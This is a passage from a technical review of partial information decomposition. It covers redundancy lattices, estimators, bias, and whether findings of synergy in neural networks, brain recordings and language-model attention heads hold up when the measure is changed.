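The attention-head studies decompose two heads at a time, even in models with hundreds of heads. Treating every head as a separate source would be more complete, but the number of components grows so quickly with the number of sources that a full decomposition is impractical beyond about five. Working with pairs avoids this growth but can miss all the synergy in a system.

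Three-bit parity is the simplest example. Let the sources be three independent fair bits, and let the target M be 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any one or two of the bits give no information about M, because the remaining bits are equally likely to make the total odd or even. All three together determine M, so the full bit of information is synergy. A researcher who decomposes each of the three pairs will find zero synergy, redundancy and unique information under MMI, BROJA, I_min or shared exclusions, even with unlimited data.

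### The redundancy lattice

Three sources can provide information in ways that two cannot. In Ehrlich's example, an observer can get the same information from source 3 alone or from sources 1 and 2 together, but not from source 1 or source 2 alone. This is redundancy between a single source and a synergistic pair.

Each component of a decomposition is called an atom, and its label lists the smallest groups of sources that provide the information. For example, the label {3}{1,2} means that the information is available from source 3 alone and also from sources 1 and 2 together. No group in a label may contain another. The label {3}{1,3} would mean the same as {3}, because anyone who has sources 1 and 3 already has source 3.

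Three sources have 18 atoms, of eight types:

| Where the information is available | Labels | Atoms | Size of smallest group | Single sources that provide it | Sources it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source | {1}{2}{3} | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Either of two sources | {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One source, or the other two together | {1}{2,3}, {2}{1,3}, {3}{1,2} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
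| One source only | {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two sources together | {1,2}{1,3}{2,3} | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either of two pairs | {1,2}{1,3}, {1,2}{2,3}, {1,3}{2,3} | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One pair only | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All three sources together | {1,2,3} | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The atoms have an order based on how easy they are to access. Atom α is below atom β if every group in β's label contains a group in α's label, so anyone who can get the information in β can also get the information in α. For example, {1}{2} is below {1}, and {1} is below {1,2}, but neither {1} nor {2} is below the other. With three sources, {1}{2}{3} is at the bottom and {1,2,3} is at the top. The atoms with this order form the redundancy lattice.

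Each atom corresponds to a list that records, for every group of sources, whether the group provides the information. Adding a source to a group can never change the answer from yes to no. The number of lists that obey this rule is a Dedekind number. Two of these lists don't describe atoms: the one in which no group provides the information, and the one in which even the empty group does. The number of atoms is therefore that Dedekind number minus two.

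| Sources | Atoms | Mutual informations between the target and a group of sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |
| 7 | 2,414,682,040,996 | 127 |

The results for seven units would fill about 19 terabytes at eight bytes per atom. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. The gap between the last two columns also widens as units are added, so Shannon's quantities determine a smaller share of the decomposition and the choice of redundancy measure determines the rest.

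### From redundancies to atoms

A redundancy measure doesn't give the atoms directly. It gives the total information that certain groups of sources share, written I∩, and this total includes every atom at or below the corresponding place in the lattice. For example, the information that sources 1 and 2 share includes whatever source 3 also shares with them. Subtracting everything lower down leaves the atom:

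Π(α) = I∩(α) − Σ Π(β), for all β below α.

This procedure is called Möbius inversion. It starts at the bottom of the lattice and works upwards. With three sources, the first steps are

Π({1}{2}{3}) = I∩({1}{2}{3})

Π({1}{2}) = I∩({1}{2}) − I∩({1}{2}{3})

Π({1}{2,3}) = I∩({1}{2,3}) − I∩({1}{2}) − I∩({1}{3}) + I∩({1}{2}{3})

Π({1}) = I(M;X₁) − I∩({1}{2,3}).

Each subtraction can add estimation error. The three-way synergy {1,2,3} combines eight redundancies, half added and half subtracted. If each has an independent random error of 0.01 bits, the synergy has a typical error of 0.03 bits. With five sources, the atom for information available from any three of them combines 1,024 redundancies, and the same errors would give a typical error of 0.32 bits. Errors from a single sample are usually correlated, so they may reinforce or partly cancel each other. Synergy is especially exposed to these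 errors because, as *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) notes, researchers mostly compute it from a redundancy function.

*The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) takes an algebraic approach to the inversion. If we write an atom directly in terms of redundancies, as in the formulas above, every coefficient is 1, −1 or 0, so we can calculate that atom without first calculating every atom below it. The faster inversion gives the same atoms, including one bit of synergy for exclusive-or and one bit of redundancy for two copies of a bit. But it doesn't reduce the number of atoms or the sampling error in the redundancies.

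### Atoms, data and definitions

The number of atoms is one of three obstacles, and removing one can leave the others in place. Another is the amount of data needed. Ten Gaussian units and a one-dimensional target have a covariance matrix with only 66 distinct entries, which a few hundred samples can estimate well, but the number of atoms is astronomical. Conversely, three units with 1,000 bins each have only 18 atoms but a billion combinations of values. Sampling bias also grows faster for three-way synergy than for synergy between two sources.

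The third obstacle is that some measures, including BROJA, are defined for only two sources. *MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) provides a program that extends BROJA's approach to three discrete sources. The program keeps each source's relationship to the target fixed and minimizes the information the sources jointly carry about the target, first for all three sources and then for each pair. Some atoms can be negative when some variables exactly determine others.

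*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a small system to show that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. The sources are two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, and the target consists of all three. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, but the target has an entropy of only 2 bits, so if no atom is negative, at least two of the sources must share information. Yet any two sources are independent and together determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of that pair, and BROJA gives zero redundancy for such a copy.

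No measure for three or more sources can therefore have non-negative atoms, stay unchanged when the target's values are relabelled, and assign zero redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent sources. BROJA satisfies all three conditions for two sources. I_min violates the last. Shared exclusions can produce negative atoms and also assigns 0.415 bits of redundancy to a copy of two independent bits.

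*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that, with three or more sources, no measure built on the lattice can always make the whole equal the sum of its parts. However, the atoms of I_min add up to the joint information for any number of sources, so the theorem must assume a stronger condition than this sum.

*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) points out that synergies added across targets can exceed a system's entropy. In the exclusive-or system, any two of the three bits have 1 bit of synergy about the third. Using each bit as the target in turn gives a total of 3 bits, but the system has only 2 bits of entropy. A researcher who uses every unit in a layer as a target therefore can't treat the summed synergy as a share of the layer's information.

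### Averaging over pairs and grouping units

The most common way around the growth is to decompose every pair of units and average:

average synergy = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ Syn(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), over all pairs i < j.

A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, each with four atoms. The pairwise method gives the right answers for exclusive-or and for two copies of a bit because those systems have only two sources. In larger systems, it discards all information that requires three or more units, as the parity example shows.

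The pairwise average can also show synergy when none is needed to recover M. Suppose M is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, and a third unit, X₃, is a copy of M. The pair X₁ and X₂ has 1 bit of synergy and the other two pairs have none, so the average over the three pairs is 0.33 bits. But X₃ alone determines M. In the full lattice, the bit belongs to {3}{1,2}, an atom that a pairwise analysis doesn't have.

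Another option is to divide the units into a few groups and treat each group as one source. With two groups, A and B, the usual four parts add up to the full joint information, and each atom of the original decomposition falls into one of them. Grouping discards the structure inside each group. The synergy between two inputs of an exclusive-or, or the redundancy between two copies of a bit, becomes unique information of A if both units are in A. If they are in different groups, the synergy or redundancy remains visible.

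Grouping the units makes parity easier to detect. The decomposition gives 1 bit of synergy whenever parity's three bits are split between the two groups. If a researcher randomly divides ten units into two groups of five, two particular units have a 56% chance of being separated, and three particular units have an 83% chance of not all landing in the same group. Repeating the analysis with several random splits would therefore reveal most synergy of this kind. Grouping also allows the use of BROJA, as in Sheelo and colleagues' analysis of the left and right visual cortex, but it doesn't reduce the data needed to estimate the joint information.

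### Representational complexity

Instead of reporting thousands of atoms, Ehrlich averages over them. Representational complexity answers the question of how many units one needs to observe together, on average, to get a piece of the information about the target:

C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(M;X),

where m(α) is the size of the smallest group in the atom's label. With non-negative atoms, C is 1 if single units provide all the information, and it equals the number of units if only the whole layer provides any. It discards how often the layer repeats the information, since {1} and {1}{2}{3} both count as 1.

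With a non-negative measure, C is 1 for two copies of a bit, 2 for exclusive-or and 3 for three-bit parity. Ehrlich uses the discrete version of shared exclusions, which gives 1.42 for exclusive-or with two binary units and 2.05 for parity with three. If each unit has eight levels and the task depends only on whether each level is in the upper or lower half, C rises to about 1.9 for exclusive-or and 2.83 for parity, although the task is the same. Values from networks with different numbers of activation levels are therefore hard to compare.

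Ehrlich applied the measure to the quantised networks described earlier. The MNIST network has seven fully connected layers, including three successive hidden layers with only five units each, so all 7,579 atoms can be calculated for them. Over 20 runs, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, trained ten times, C in the last two five-unit layers stayed level until about the tenth epoch and then fell to nearly 1.

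To test whether C declines only because the hidden layers come to resemble the output layer, which has one unit per digit and a C of exactly 1, Ehrlich trained the MNIST network to output the digit as a binary code, which has a C of 1.46. The hidden layers' C rose briefly and then fell below 1.46, so resemblance to the output code did not fully explain the decline.

C was also higher on test images than on training images late in training, and the gap was especially wide when the network had to memorise random labels. The gap might reflect overfitting, but sampling bias could also contribute because the test images are only a sample of possible inputs.

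For wider layers, Ehrlich tried two shortcuts on a ten-unit layer. The first, subsampling, uses five randomly chosen units as the sources. With 26 random choices for each of 20 runs, C again fell during training, but the values varied a lot. Subsampling gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the C of the whole layer. It misses synergy among more than five units, which makes C too low, but it can also make C too high, as when two sampled units provide a bit synergistically that an unsampled unit provides alone.

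The second shortcut, coarse-graining, merges every d units into one source. If C′ is the complexity of the merged sources, then

C′ ≤ C ≤ d × C′.

This holds because any group of k units spans at least k/d and at most k merged sources. The same limits therefore apply to the smallest group for each atom, and to the average. Merging the two inputs of an exclusive-or gives C′ = 1, while the true value is 2, the upper limit. For two copies of a bit, both values are 1. When the ten units were merged into five pairs, C fell during training much as it had in the five-unit layers.

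The bounds become very loose in wide layers. For example, merging 500 units into five sources leaves a factor of 100 between the upper and lower bounds. The proof also multiplies each inequality by the value of the atom, which is valid only if the atom isn't negative. The shared-exclusions measure that Ehrlich used can produce negative atoms, so the proof doesn't guarantee the bounds for that measure.

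Ehrlich also compared C with an earlier measure by Reing and colleagues, which uses only Shannon information. It subtracts the average information that k − 1 units have about the label from the average for k units, and counts the difference as information of order k. The resulting complexity is correctly 2 for exclusive-or and 3 for parity. In the MNIST network, it fell only in the early epochs, when C also fell, and unlike C it didn't decrease from layer to layer.

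### Shannon invariants

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, found averages over the atoms that don't depend on the redundancy measure at all. The average degree of redundancy is the average number of single units that provide a piece of the information. To calculate it, add up the information in each unit and divide by the joint information:

r̄ = Σ I(M;Xᵢ) / I(M;X).

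The formula works because the sum counts each atom once for every unit that provides it. Information that three units each provide appears in three terms, while purely synergistic information appears in none.

The average degree of vulnerability is the average number of units that a piece of information can't do without. It uses what each unit adds when all the others, written X₋ᵢ, are already known:

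v̄ = Σ I(M;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) / I(M;X).

For two copies of a bit, r̄ is 2, and v̄ is 0 because either copy can be removed without losing information. For exclusive-or and three-bit parity, r̄ is 0, and v̄ is 2 and 3 respectively. Computing both averages for a layer of n units takes 2n + 1 mutual informations. For seven units that is 15, while the full decomposition has 2.4 trillion atoms.

The averages don't measure the amounts of synergy and redundancy. Both averages are 1 when each of two units copies a different bit of the target. They are also 1 in the letter-and-digit system, but BROJA finds synergy and redundancy only in that system.

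If no atom is negative, the averages still give lower bounds on synergy and redundancy. At least a fraction 1 − r̄ of the information is unavailable from any single unit, so r̄ = 0.3 means that at least 70% is synergistic in this sense. Similarly, at least a fraction (r̄ − 1)/(n − 1) of the information is available from more than one unit. For r̄ = 3, this bound is 50% for a layer of five units but only 2% for a layer of 100.

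Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten quantised MNIST networks, again with three five-unit hidden layers. The degree of redundancy rose sharply in the first epoch, then changed little in the first two hidden layers but kept rising in the third. It was higher in later layers. The degree of vulnerability fell during training and was lower in later layers. This supports Ehrlich's finding that information becomes easier to access in later layers, without relying on shared exclusions. The networks are very similar, though, so the result is not evidence that the pattern holds in other architectures.

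They also studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a narrow layer (the bottleneck) and then reconstructs it. The target was the input image, which showed a face. Narrower bottlenecks had less redundancy and more vulnerability. With a 128-unit bottleneck, the degree of vulnerability was zero in every layer, probably because a layer with so many units can still identify each image in the dataset when one unit is missing. If so, the zero reflects the width of the layers and the size of the dataset more than anything the network learned.

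Estimating Shannon invariants still requires enough data to estimate the joint information of the whole layer, which appears in both formulas. Suppose five units have three bins each, the target has ten labels, and there are 10,000 samples. Suppose also that the true joint information is 0.5 bits, split equally among the units without overlap, so that r̄ and v̄ are both 1. By the first-order bias formula, the estimated joint information will be about 0.66 bits, while the single-unit estimates barely change. The estimate of r̄ falls to 0.77, which falsely implies that at least 23% of the information is synergistic, and the estimate of v̄ rises to 1.56. Gutknecht and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the training set as the whole population.

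### Higher-order information in Gaussian systems

Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, extend the idea behind BROJA to many sources and many targets. They consider every joint distribution q that preserves the relationship between each single source Xᵢ and each single target Mⱼ. The lowest joint information among these distributions is what the pairwise relationships can account for:

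W = min over all such q of I_q(M;X).

The rest, I(M;X) − W, is higher-order information. With two sources and one target, W is BROJA's union information and the higher-order information is BROJA's synergy. For three-bit parity, each source is independent of the target, so W is zero and the full bit is higher-order. For two copies of a bit, W is 1 bit and the higher-order information is zero. The method doesn't distinguish redundant from unique information or show how many units the higher-order information requires.

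The published program assumes that the variables are Gaussian. It fixes their variances and the covariances between sources and targets, then adjusts the covariances among the sources and among the targets to minimize the joint information. Liardi and colleagues proved that this problem is convex and has a single solution, so the search can't stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. If there are several targets, a non-Gaussian distribution might have even less joint information, and the program would then underestimate the higher-order information.

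The program uses only covariances, so it would return zero for the parity system, whose covariances are all zero. Liardi and colleagues did find higher-order information in a Gaussian analogue of exclusive-or, but almost none in systems where each variable predicted only its own future or only the other variable's future.

As in a Gaussian PID with two sources, independent noisy readings of the same quantity also add to the higher-order information. Suppose 100 units each read one number M with a gain of 1 and independent noise, and that M and each unit's noise have variance 1. One unit carries 0.5 bits about M, and the whole layer carries 3.33 bits. Each unit would have the same relationship with M if all the units were identical, so W is 0.5 bits and the remaining 2.83 bits are higher-order.

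In tests on random Gaussian systems, the error in W fell below 5% for the smaller systems at modest sample sizes, and below 1% for every size tested at 10,000 samples. The relative error in the higher-order information can be much larger. If the joint information is 10 bits and W is 9, the higher-order information is 1 bit, so a 5% error in W changes it by 45%. The tests also used the proportional bias correction, which Lorenz and colleagues later found unreliable.

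Liardi and colleagues applied the method to electrical recordings from a macaque's brain. Higher-order information made up a larger share of the total when the animal was awake than when it was asleep or sedated. They calculated it for pairs of electrodes, which did not require a method for large systems. Their analysis of recordings from mice is a better test of such a method because it used groups of 2 to 11 recording sites. Higher-order information was greatest when the mice made correct visual decisions and lowest when they watched passively, and the differences were larger for bigger groups.

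### The methods compared on four small systems

The table gives each method's exact values for binary units with known probabilities. In the last system, M is the exclusive-or of two units, and a third unit is a copy of M. For grouping, the units are in two groups, and neither group contains all of them.

| Method | Two copies of one bit | Exclusive-or | Three-bit parity | Exclusive-or with a copy of M | Needs joint information of the whole layer |
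|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average synergy over pairs (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | no |
| Synergy between two groups, BROJA (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Representational complexity, non-negative atoms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Representational complexity, shared exclusions | 1 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 1.25 | yes |
| Average degree of redundancy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Average degree of vulnerability | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | yes |
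| Higher-order information (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Averaging over pairs fails on parity, unlike the other methods, but it is the only one that doesn't need an estimate for the whole layer. With 20 binary units and ten labels, the probability table for one pair has 40 cells, while the table for the whole layer has more than ten million. A researcher with a few thousand samples could fill only the smaller table, and would need the Gaussian formulas or another assumption about the distribution to use the other methods on the full layer.

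## Which findings survive a change of estimator

A finding about synergy and redundancy can survive a change of estimator in three ways. The value can stay the same, as when two estimators both give 0.3 bits of synergy. The ranking can stay the same, as when both estimators find more synergy in the middle layers of a network than in the early layers, even though the amounts differ. The sign of the difference between synergy and redundancy can stay the same, which means both estimators find more synergy than redundancy, or both find less.

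If a change of estimator leaves every value the same, it also preserves the order of the layers and the sign of synergy minus redundancy. But either the order or the sign can change without the other. For example, an error that adds 0.3 bits to every synergy estimate keeps the layers in the same order but can make a mostly redundant layer look mostly synergistic.

### What fixes the sign

Synergy minus redundancy equals the co-information, so the sign of this difference is the same under every redundancy measure that obeys the three equations, even one that allows negative parts. If a researcher switches from MMI to BROJA and again finds more redundancy than synergy, the second result adds no evidence.

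*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) discusses a preprint on networks of psychiatric symptoms that reported consistent qualitative patterns across five redundancy measures. The equations guaranteed that the measures would agree on whether a pair was mostly redundant or mostly synergistic. Only the ranking of pairs by their share of synergy could have differed between measures.

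The sign of the co-information can still change with the estimator. In the earlier binning example, where each of two sources determines the target, the co-information is −0.92 bits, but it becomes +0.42 bits with two equal-width bins per source. Sampling bias can also reverse the sign, as it did in the recordings from auditory cortex.

The Gaussian assumption can also reverse the sign of the co-information. Suppose the target has two independent components. Both sources contain the same noisy reading of the first component, which provides 0.5 bits about it, and their other activations together determine the sign of the second, as in the continuous sign example. The system has 1 bit of synergy from the signs and 0.5 bits of redundancy from the shared reading, so the co-information is +0.5 bits. The Gaussian formulas miss the synergy and give −0.5 bits.

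### Agreement between measures on Gaussian data

Barrett proved that BROJA, I_min and MMI give identical values when the variables are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. Agreement among the three on such data is therefore not evidence that a finding is robust. A useful check needs a measure that can give a different value, and Van Santen and colleagues discuss two.

Hi-Fi began as a method for judging the importance of features in a predictive model. For two sources, it sets the smaller of redundancy and synergy to zero and the larger to the absolute value of the co-information. I_dep derives unique information from maximum-entropy distributions that preserve some of the pairwise relationships between variables.

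Every other non-negative decomposition adds the same amount, the overlap, to both Hi-Fi's synergy and its redundancy, and subtracts it from each source's unique information. MMI adds the largest overlap possible. For any distribution, the overlap never decreases from Hi-Fi to I_dep to BROJA to MMI.

The next table shows two Gaussian systems in which both sources have the same correlation with the target. The values are in bits.

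| Correlation with the target | Correlation between sources | Co-information | Synergy: BROJA, I_min and MMI | Synergy: I_dep | Synergy: Hi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | +0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

BROJA, I_min and MMI all give more synergy in the second system than in the first, while I_dep and Hi-Fi give nonzero synergy only in the first. A researcher comparing two layers with these covariances could therefore rank their synergy in either order, depending on the measure.

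Some claims hold under every non-negative measure. If the co-information is positive, synergy is at least that large. If one source carries 0.2 bits more about the target than the other, the stronger source has at least 0.2 bits of unique information. Whether the weaker source has any unique information can depend on the measure.

Much of the synergy under MMI can be overlap. Van Santen and colleagues simulated binary targets whose log-odds were a weighted sum of the two sources, with no interaction term. MMI gave synergy worth more than 1% of the joint information in 86% of these systems. In 46%, MMI gave synergy but the co-information was not positive, so all of the synergy was overlap. Across all the systems, overlap made up 68% of MMI's synergy. When they added an interaction term, the share was still 44%.

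Hi-Fi is biased toward low synergy and high unique information. In the letter-and-digit system, one bit of redundancy cancels one bit of synergy in the co-information, so Hi-Fi gives zero for both. It also gives the largest unique information that any non-negative decomposition allows.

One part of synergy can be tested without choosing a redundancy measure. The researcher fits the maximum-entropy distribution that has the same pairwise distributions as the data, then measures how much lower the entropy of the real distribution is. The difference is 1 bit for exclusive-or, and I_dep, BROJA, I_min and MMI all give at least this much synergy. A standard likelihood-ratio test shows whether the difference is larger than sampling error would explain, provided the contingency table is not too sparse. For three jointly Gaussian variables the difference is zero, so a Gaussian PID cannot provide this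 evidence.

### Measures that jump

Probabilities estimated from a finite sample are slightly wrong, but if a measure is continuous, small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the result. In *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that, for two sources with finitely many values, I_min, MMI, BROJA and I_dep are continuous. I_red (an early alternative to I_min), I_ccs and a family of measures based on common information are not. I_IG is defined only if every combination of values has a positive probability.

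I_red compares the target's distribution given each value of one source with mixtures of the target's distributions given the values of the other source. A value that determines the target widens the range of possible mixtures, however rare that value is. In one example from Rauh and colleagues, each source has such a rare value. Redundancy is 0.165 bits if the rare values never occur, but it approaches 0.311 bits as their probability shrinks towards zero.

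Suppose each rare value has a probability of 0.0005. A sample of 1,000 then contains both about 15% of the time. Some samples would give a redundancy near 0.31 bits and most about 0.17, depending on one or two observations. Binned activations often have rare bins, so this could easily happen in a network.

Measures based on common information can change by a larger amount. If two binary units always agree and the target is a copy of both, these measures give 1 bit of redundancy. If the units disagree on one input in a million, their estimate drops to zero, while BROJA's stays close to 1 bit.

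Continuous measures can still have kinks, which cause smaller errors. MMI redundancy is the smaller of two estimated mutual informations. When the true values are equal, the smaller estimate is too low on average. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits would then lower both MMI's redundancy and its synergy by about 0.03 bits.

### A binned and a Gaussian estimate of the same data

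Few studies apply both a discrete and a Gaussian estimator to the same recordings. Lorenz and colleagues applied both to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Thirty people saw a series of visual samples and estimated the average angle that had generated them. The target was the angle of the first sample, and the sources were the activity of three visual areas, V1, V2 and V3, each represented by one number. Both the activity and the angles were approximately Gaussian, so either estimator was reasonable.

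The discrete version used three equal-population bins for each area and three for the angle, with between 519 and 864 trials per person. Activity recorded before the sample appeared can't carry information about an angle the person has not yet seen, so the true value for that period is zero. Without correction, the discrete estimator still gave considerable joint information and synergy there, and the corrections removed both.

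After the sample appeared, synergy again seemed to be present and larger than redundancy in the uncorrected discrete estimates. The bias in synergy was about 17 times the corrected value, and neither synergy nor redundancy was significant after correction. The Gaussian estimates had little bias, and their corrected values were very similar to the discrete ones.

The two estimators initially gave such different results because the discrete one can pick up many more chance relationships. Its table can depart from independence in 52 ways, which gives a first-order joint bias of 0.04 to 0.07 bits. The Gaussian estimate depends on only three correlations with the target, so its bias is at most about 0.004 bits.

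This is good evidence that the corrections work, but a weak test of whether a real synergy would survive a change of estimator, because both estimators found almost none. Both used three-source MMI, so only the estimator differed.

Lorenz and colleagues then used 98 areas in three groups: visual cortex, prefrontal cortex, and somatosensory and motor cortex. This time they found significant redundancy, with little or no synergy. A discrete estimator can't handle so many dimensions, so it can't be used to check this result. The uncorrected joint information before the sample appeared was about 0.1 bits, which is what the first-order Gaussian formula predicts for 98 source dimensions and this many trials.

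The two estimators disagree on some kinds of data. The Gaussian formulas gave extremely low information in two of the three sets of spiking recordings. A likely reason is that the relationships weren't linear. A hippocampal neuron that fires only near the middle of a track may have almost no correlation with position, and the 399 sounds played to the monkey have no natural numerical order.

### More synergy after the parts are separated

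Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, showed that when the target is the sources' own future, MMI cannot distinguish an integrated system from separate parts that each resemble their own past. Synergy under MMI can even increase when the parts stop interacting, as long as each part keeps the same correlation with its own previous value.

Suppose the next value of X is 0.5 times its current value, plus 0.3 times the current value of Y, plus independent noise. Y follows the same rule with the roles reversed. Each variable then has a correlation of 0.64 with its own previous value. For comparison, take two variables that never interact but each have the same correlation with their own previous value. The sources are the two current values, and the target is the pair of next values. The table gives the results in bits.

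| System | Joint information | MMI: redundancy | MMI: synergy | BROJA: redundancy | BROJA: synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Separate | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

MMI assigns more synergy to the separate variables, while BROJA assigns them none. The variables are Gaussian and their covariances are known exactly, so neither more data nor a better estimator would remove this disagreement. Barrett's result does not apply to this comparison because the target has two dimensions.

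*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) found a similar pattern in coupled random walkers. As the coupling grew stronger, synergy under MMI fell as a share of the joint information, and redundancy rose. The paper concludes that MMI's synergy measures complementarity more than interaction. After a causal intervention on the walkers, the share of synergy rose with coupling, so part of the original pattern came from correlations the walkers had built up over time.

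### Comparing systems with different amounts of information

A difference in synergy between two systems may reflect only a difference in total information. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, illustrate this with a Gaussian target that is the average of two correlated sources plus noise. They vary only the noise. The table gives MMI values in bits at the lowest and highest noise levels.

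| Noise variance | Joint information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as a share of the joint information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

More noise turns a mostly synergistic system into a mostly redundant one. This reversal changes the sign of the co-information, so every redundancy measure would show it. Dividing by the joint information doesn't correct for the noise, because synergy and redundancy don't grow in proportion to it.

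Liardi and colleagues propose a normalisation called NuMIT, which compares each system with random systems that have the same joint information:

1. Calculate the joint information and the decomposition of the real system.
2. Draw a random system of the same size. In the Gaussian case, this means random coefficients linking the sources to the target and random covariance matrices for the sources and the noise. Then adjust the strength of the noise until the joint information matches that of the real system.
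3. Decompose the random system, and repeat the process many times.
4. Report the percentile of the real system's synergy among the random systems, and do the same for the other parts.

A synergy at the 90th percentile is therefore high for a system with that much information, whatever its value in bits. When the researchers varied the noise in simple Gaussian systems, these percentiles stayed almost constant.

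They applied the method to MEG recordings of people who had taken ketamine, LSD or psilocybin, with 14 to 19 people per drug. For each person, they repeatedly chose ten brain regions, split them into two sources, and used the regions' joint next state as the target. They fitted a linear model that predicts each region's next value from the current values of all ten.

Measured in bits, every part of the decomposition was lower under the drugs than under placebo, because the joint information was lower. After division by the joint information, most differences were not significant, and the few significant ones did not match across drugs. With NuMIT, synergy was higher and redundancy lower under all three drugs. It is therefore defensible to say from these data that psychedelics reduce the amount of synergy, and also that they increase synergy relative to random systems.

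NuMIT also increased the agreement between redundancy measures. Liardi and colleagues compared each drug's effect on each person under MMI and I_ccs, one of the measures that can jump. For synergy, the correlation between the two sets of effects ranged from −0.44 to 0.22 after simple division and from 0.69 to 0.79 after NuMIT. For redundancy, the ranges were −0.15 to 0.49 and 0.72 to 0.76. The improvement was statistically significant in three of the six comparisons. I_dep gave similar results.

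All of these analyses used the same fitted linear models, so they do not test the Gaussian assumption. The percentiles also depend on how the random systems are drawn, and random covariance matrices may not resemble those of any brain. Varley's criticism is also relevant because the target was the regions' own future. If the drugs made regions more independent, that could raise MMI's synergy, although I_dep's similar result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

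### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

These problems affect the proposal by Riedl and Rosas to use synergy as a test of emergence in AI systems. They note that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many different things, including interactions between attention heads, teams of agents that outperform their members, and people who work better with an AI system than either does alone. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. Their criterion doesn't depend on a performance metric, unlike a sudden jump in a benchmark score, which can be an artefact of the scoring method.

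They acknowledge several limits, including those of pairwise tests and full decompositions. No redundancy measure is best for every purpose, so researchers must choose one that suits their data. Outside the Gaussian case, MMI is only an upper bound on redundancy. They argue that the concepts are still useful when nobody can calculate the values, for instance to distinguish "integration" in which all the parts carry the same information from "integration" in which the parts complement each other.

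The choice of measure matters more to this proposal than those limits suggest. In 800 random distributions, Van Santen and colleagues found that BROJA gave positive values for both redundancy and synergy in 91–100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution. If any synergy above zero counts as emergence, almost every system would qualify as emergent. A stricter criterion would require positive co-information, which guarantees synergy under every non-negative measure, but it would miss synergy that redundancy cancels out.

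Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl that used two tests of emergence. Ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One test used MMI to measure the synergy that pairs of agents had about their own joint future. The other measured the information that the group's error carried about its next value, minus the information that each agent carried about that value. Both results were significantly above zero.

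Both tests can give positive results when the agents don't interact. The table above shows that MMI assigns synergy to separate variables. The other test uses only mutual information, so changing the redundancy measure can't affect it, but it can still give a positive value for independent agents. Suppose ten independent agents each produce a Gaussian series with a correlation of 0.9 between successive values. The sum of their values carries 1.20 bits about the next sum, and each agent's value carries 0.06 bits about the next sum. The test subtracts the agents' total from the first figure and gives 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59 bits, although no agent affects another.

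The study's results held under several bias corrections, with two redundancy measures, in the early rounds alone, and against a null model that accounted for each series' dependence on its own past. The null model is the most relevant check because it addresses the weakness that both tests share.

### The language-model ranking

The claim that middle layers are synergistic comes from ranks, so it is about relative order. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared model families, tested experts, and followed Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints, through training. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce it.

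The checkpoints also rule out some estimation errors. The number of heads and the response length stay the same during training, so a bias that depended only on these would also appear in the untrained model. However, training may change how smoothly a head's output varies from one token to the next, and this smoothness affects both the sampling bias and MMI's synergy.

The study reports no results with a different redundancy measure, estimator or bias correction, or with a summary of each head other than the norm. Zhang and colleagues' replication and the removal and retraining experiments don't show whether the findings would survive such changes, because they rely on the same kind of score.

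The co-information does not guarantee this ranking, even for a single pair of heads. The study uses two of the sixteen components of a decomposition over time, and Shannon's quantities do not determine the difference between those two. In the earlier example of two unrelated heads, synergy exceeds redundancy by 2.40 bits under MMI. With the same mutual informations, a decomposition that treats each head's information about its own future as unique gives zero for both.

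Pairing each head's norms with another head's norms from a different prompt would be a useful test that takes little compute. The two series could not have interacted, so most of any remaining synergy would come from the measure, sampling bias and each head's dependence on its own past. If the middle layers still ranked highest, the pattern would be weak evidence of how heads combine information. Repeating the ranking with I_dep or I_ccs, and with a few principal components in place of the norm, would show whether it depends on the choice of measure or on the use of norms.

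The next table sets out what researchers have tried for the main findings.

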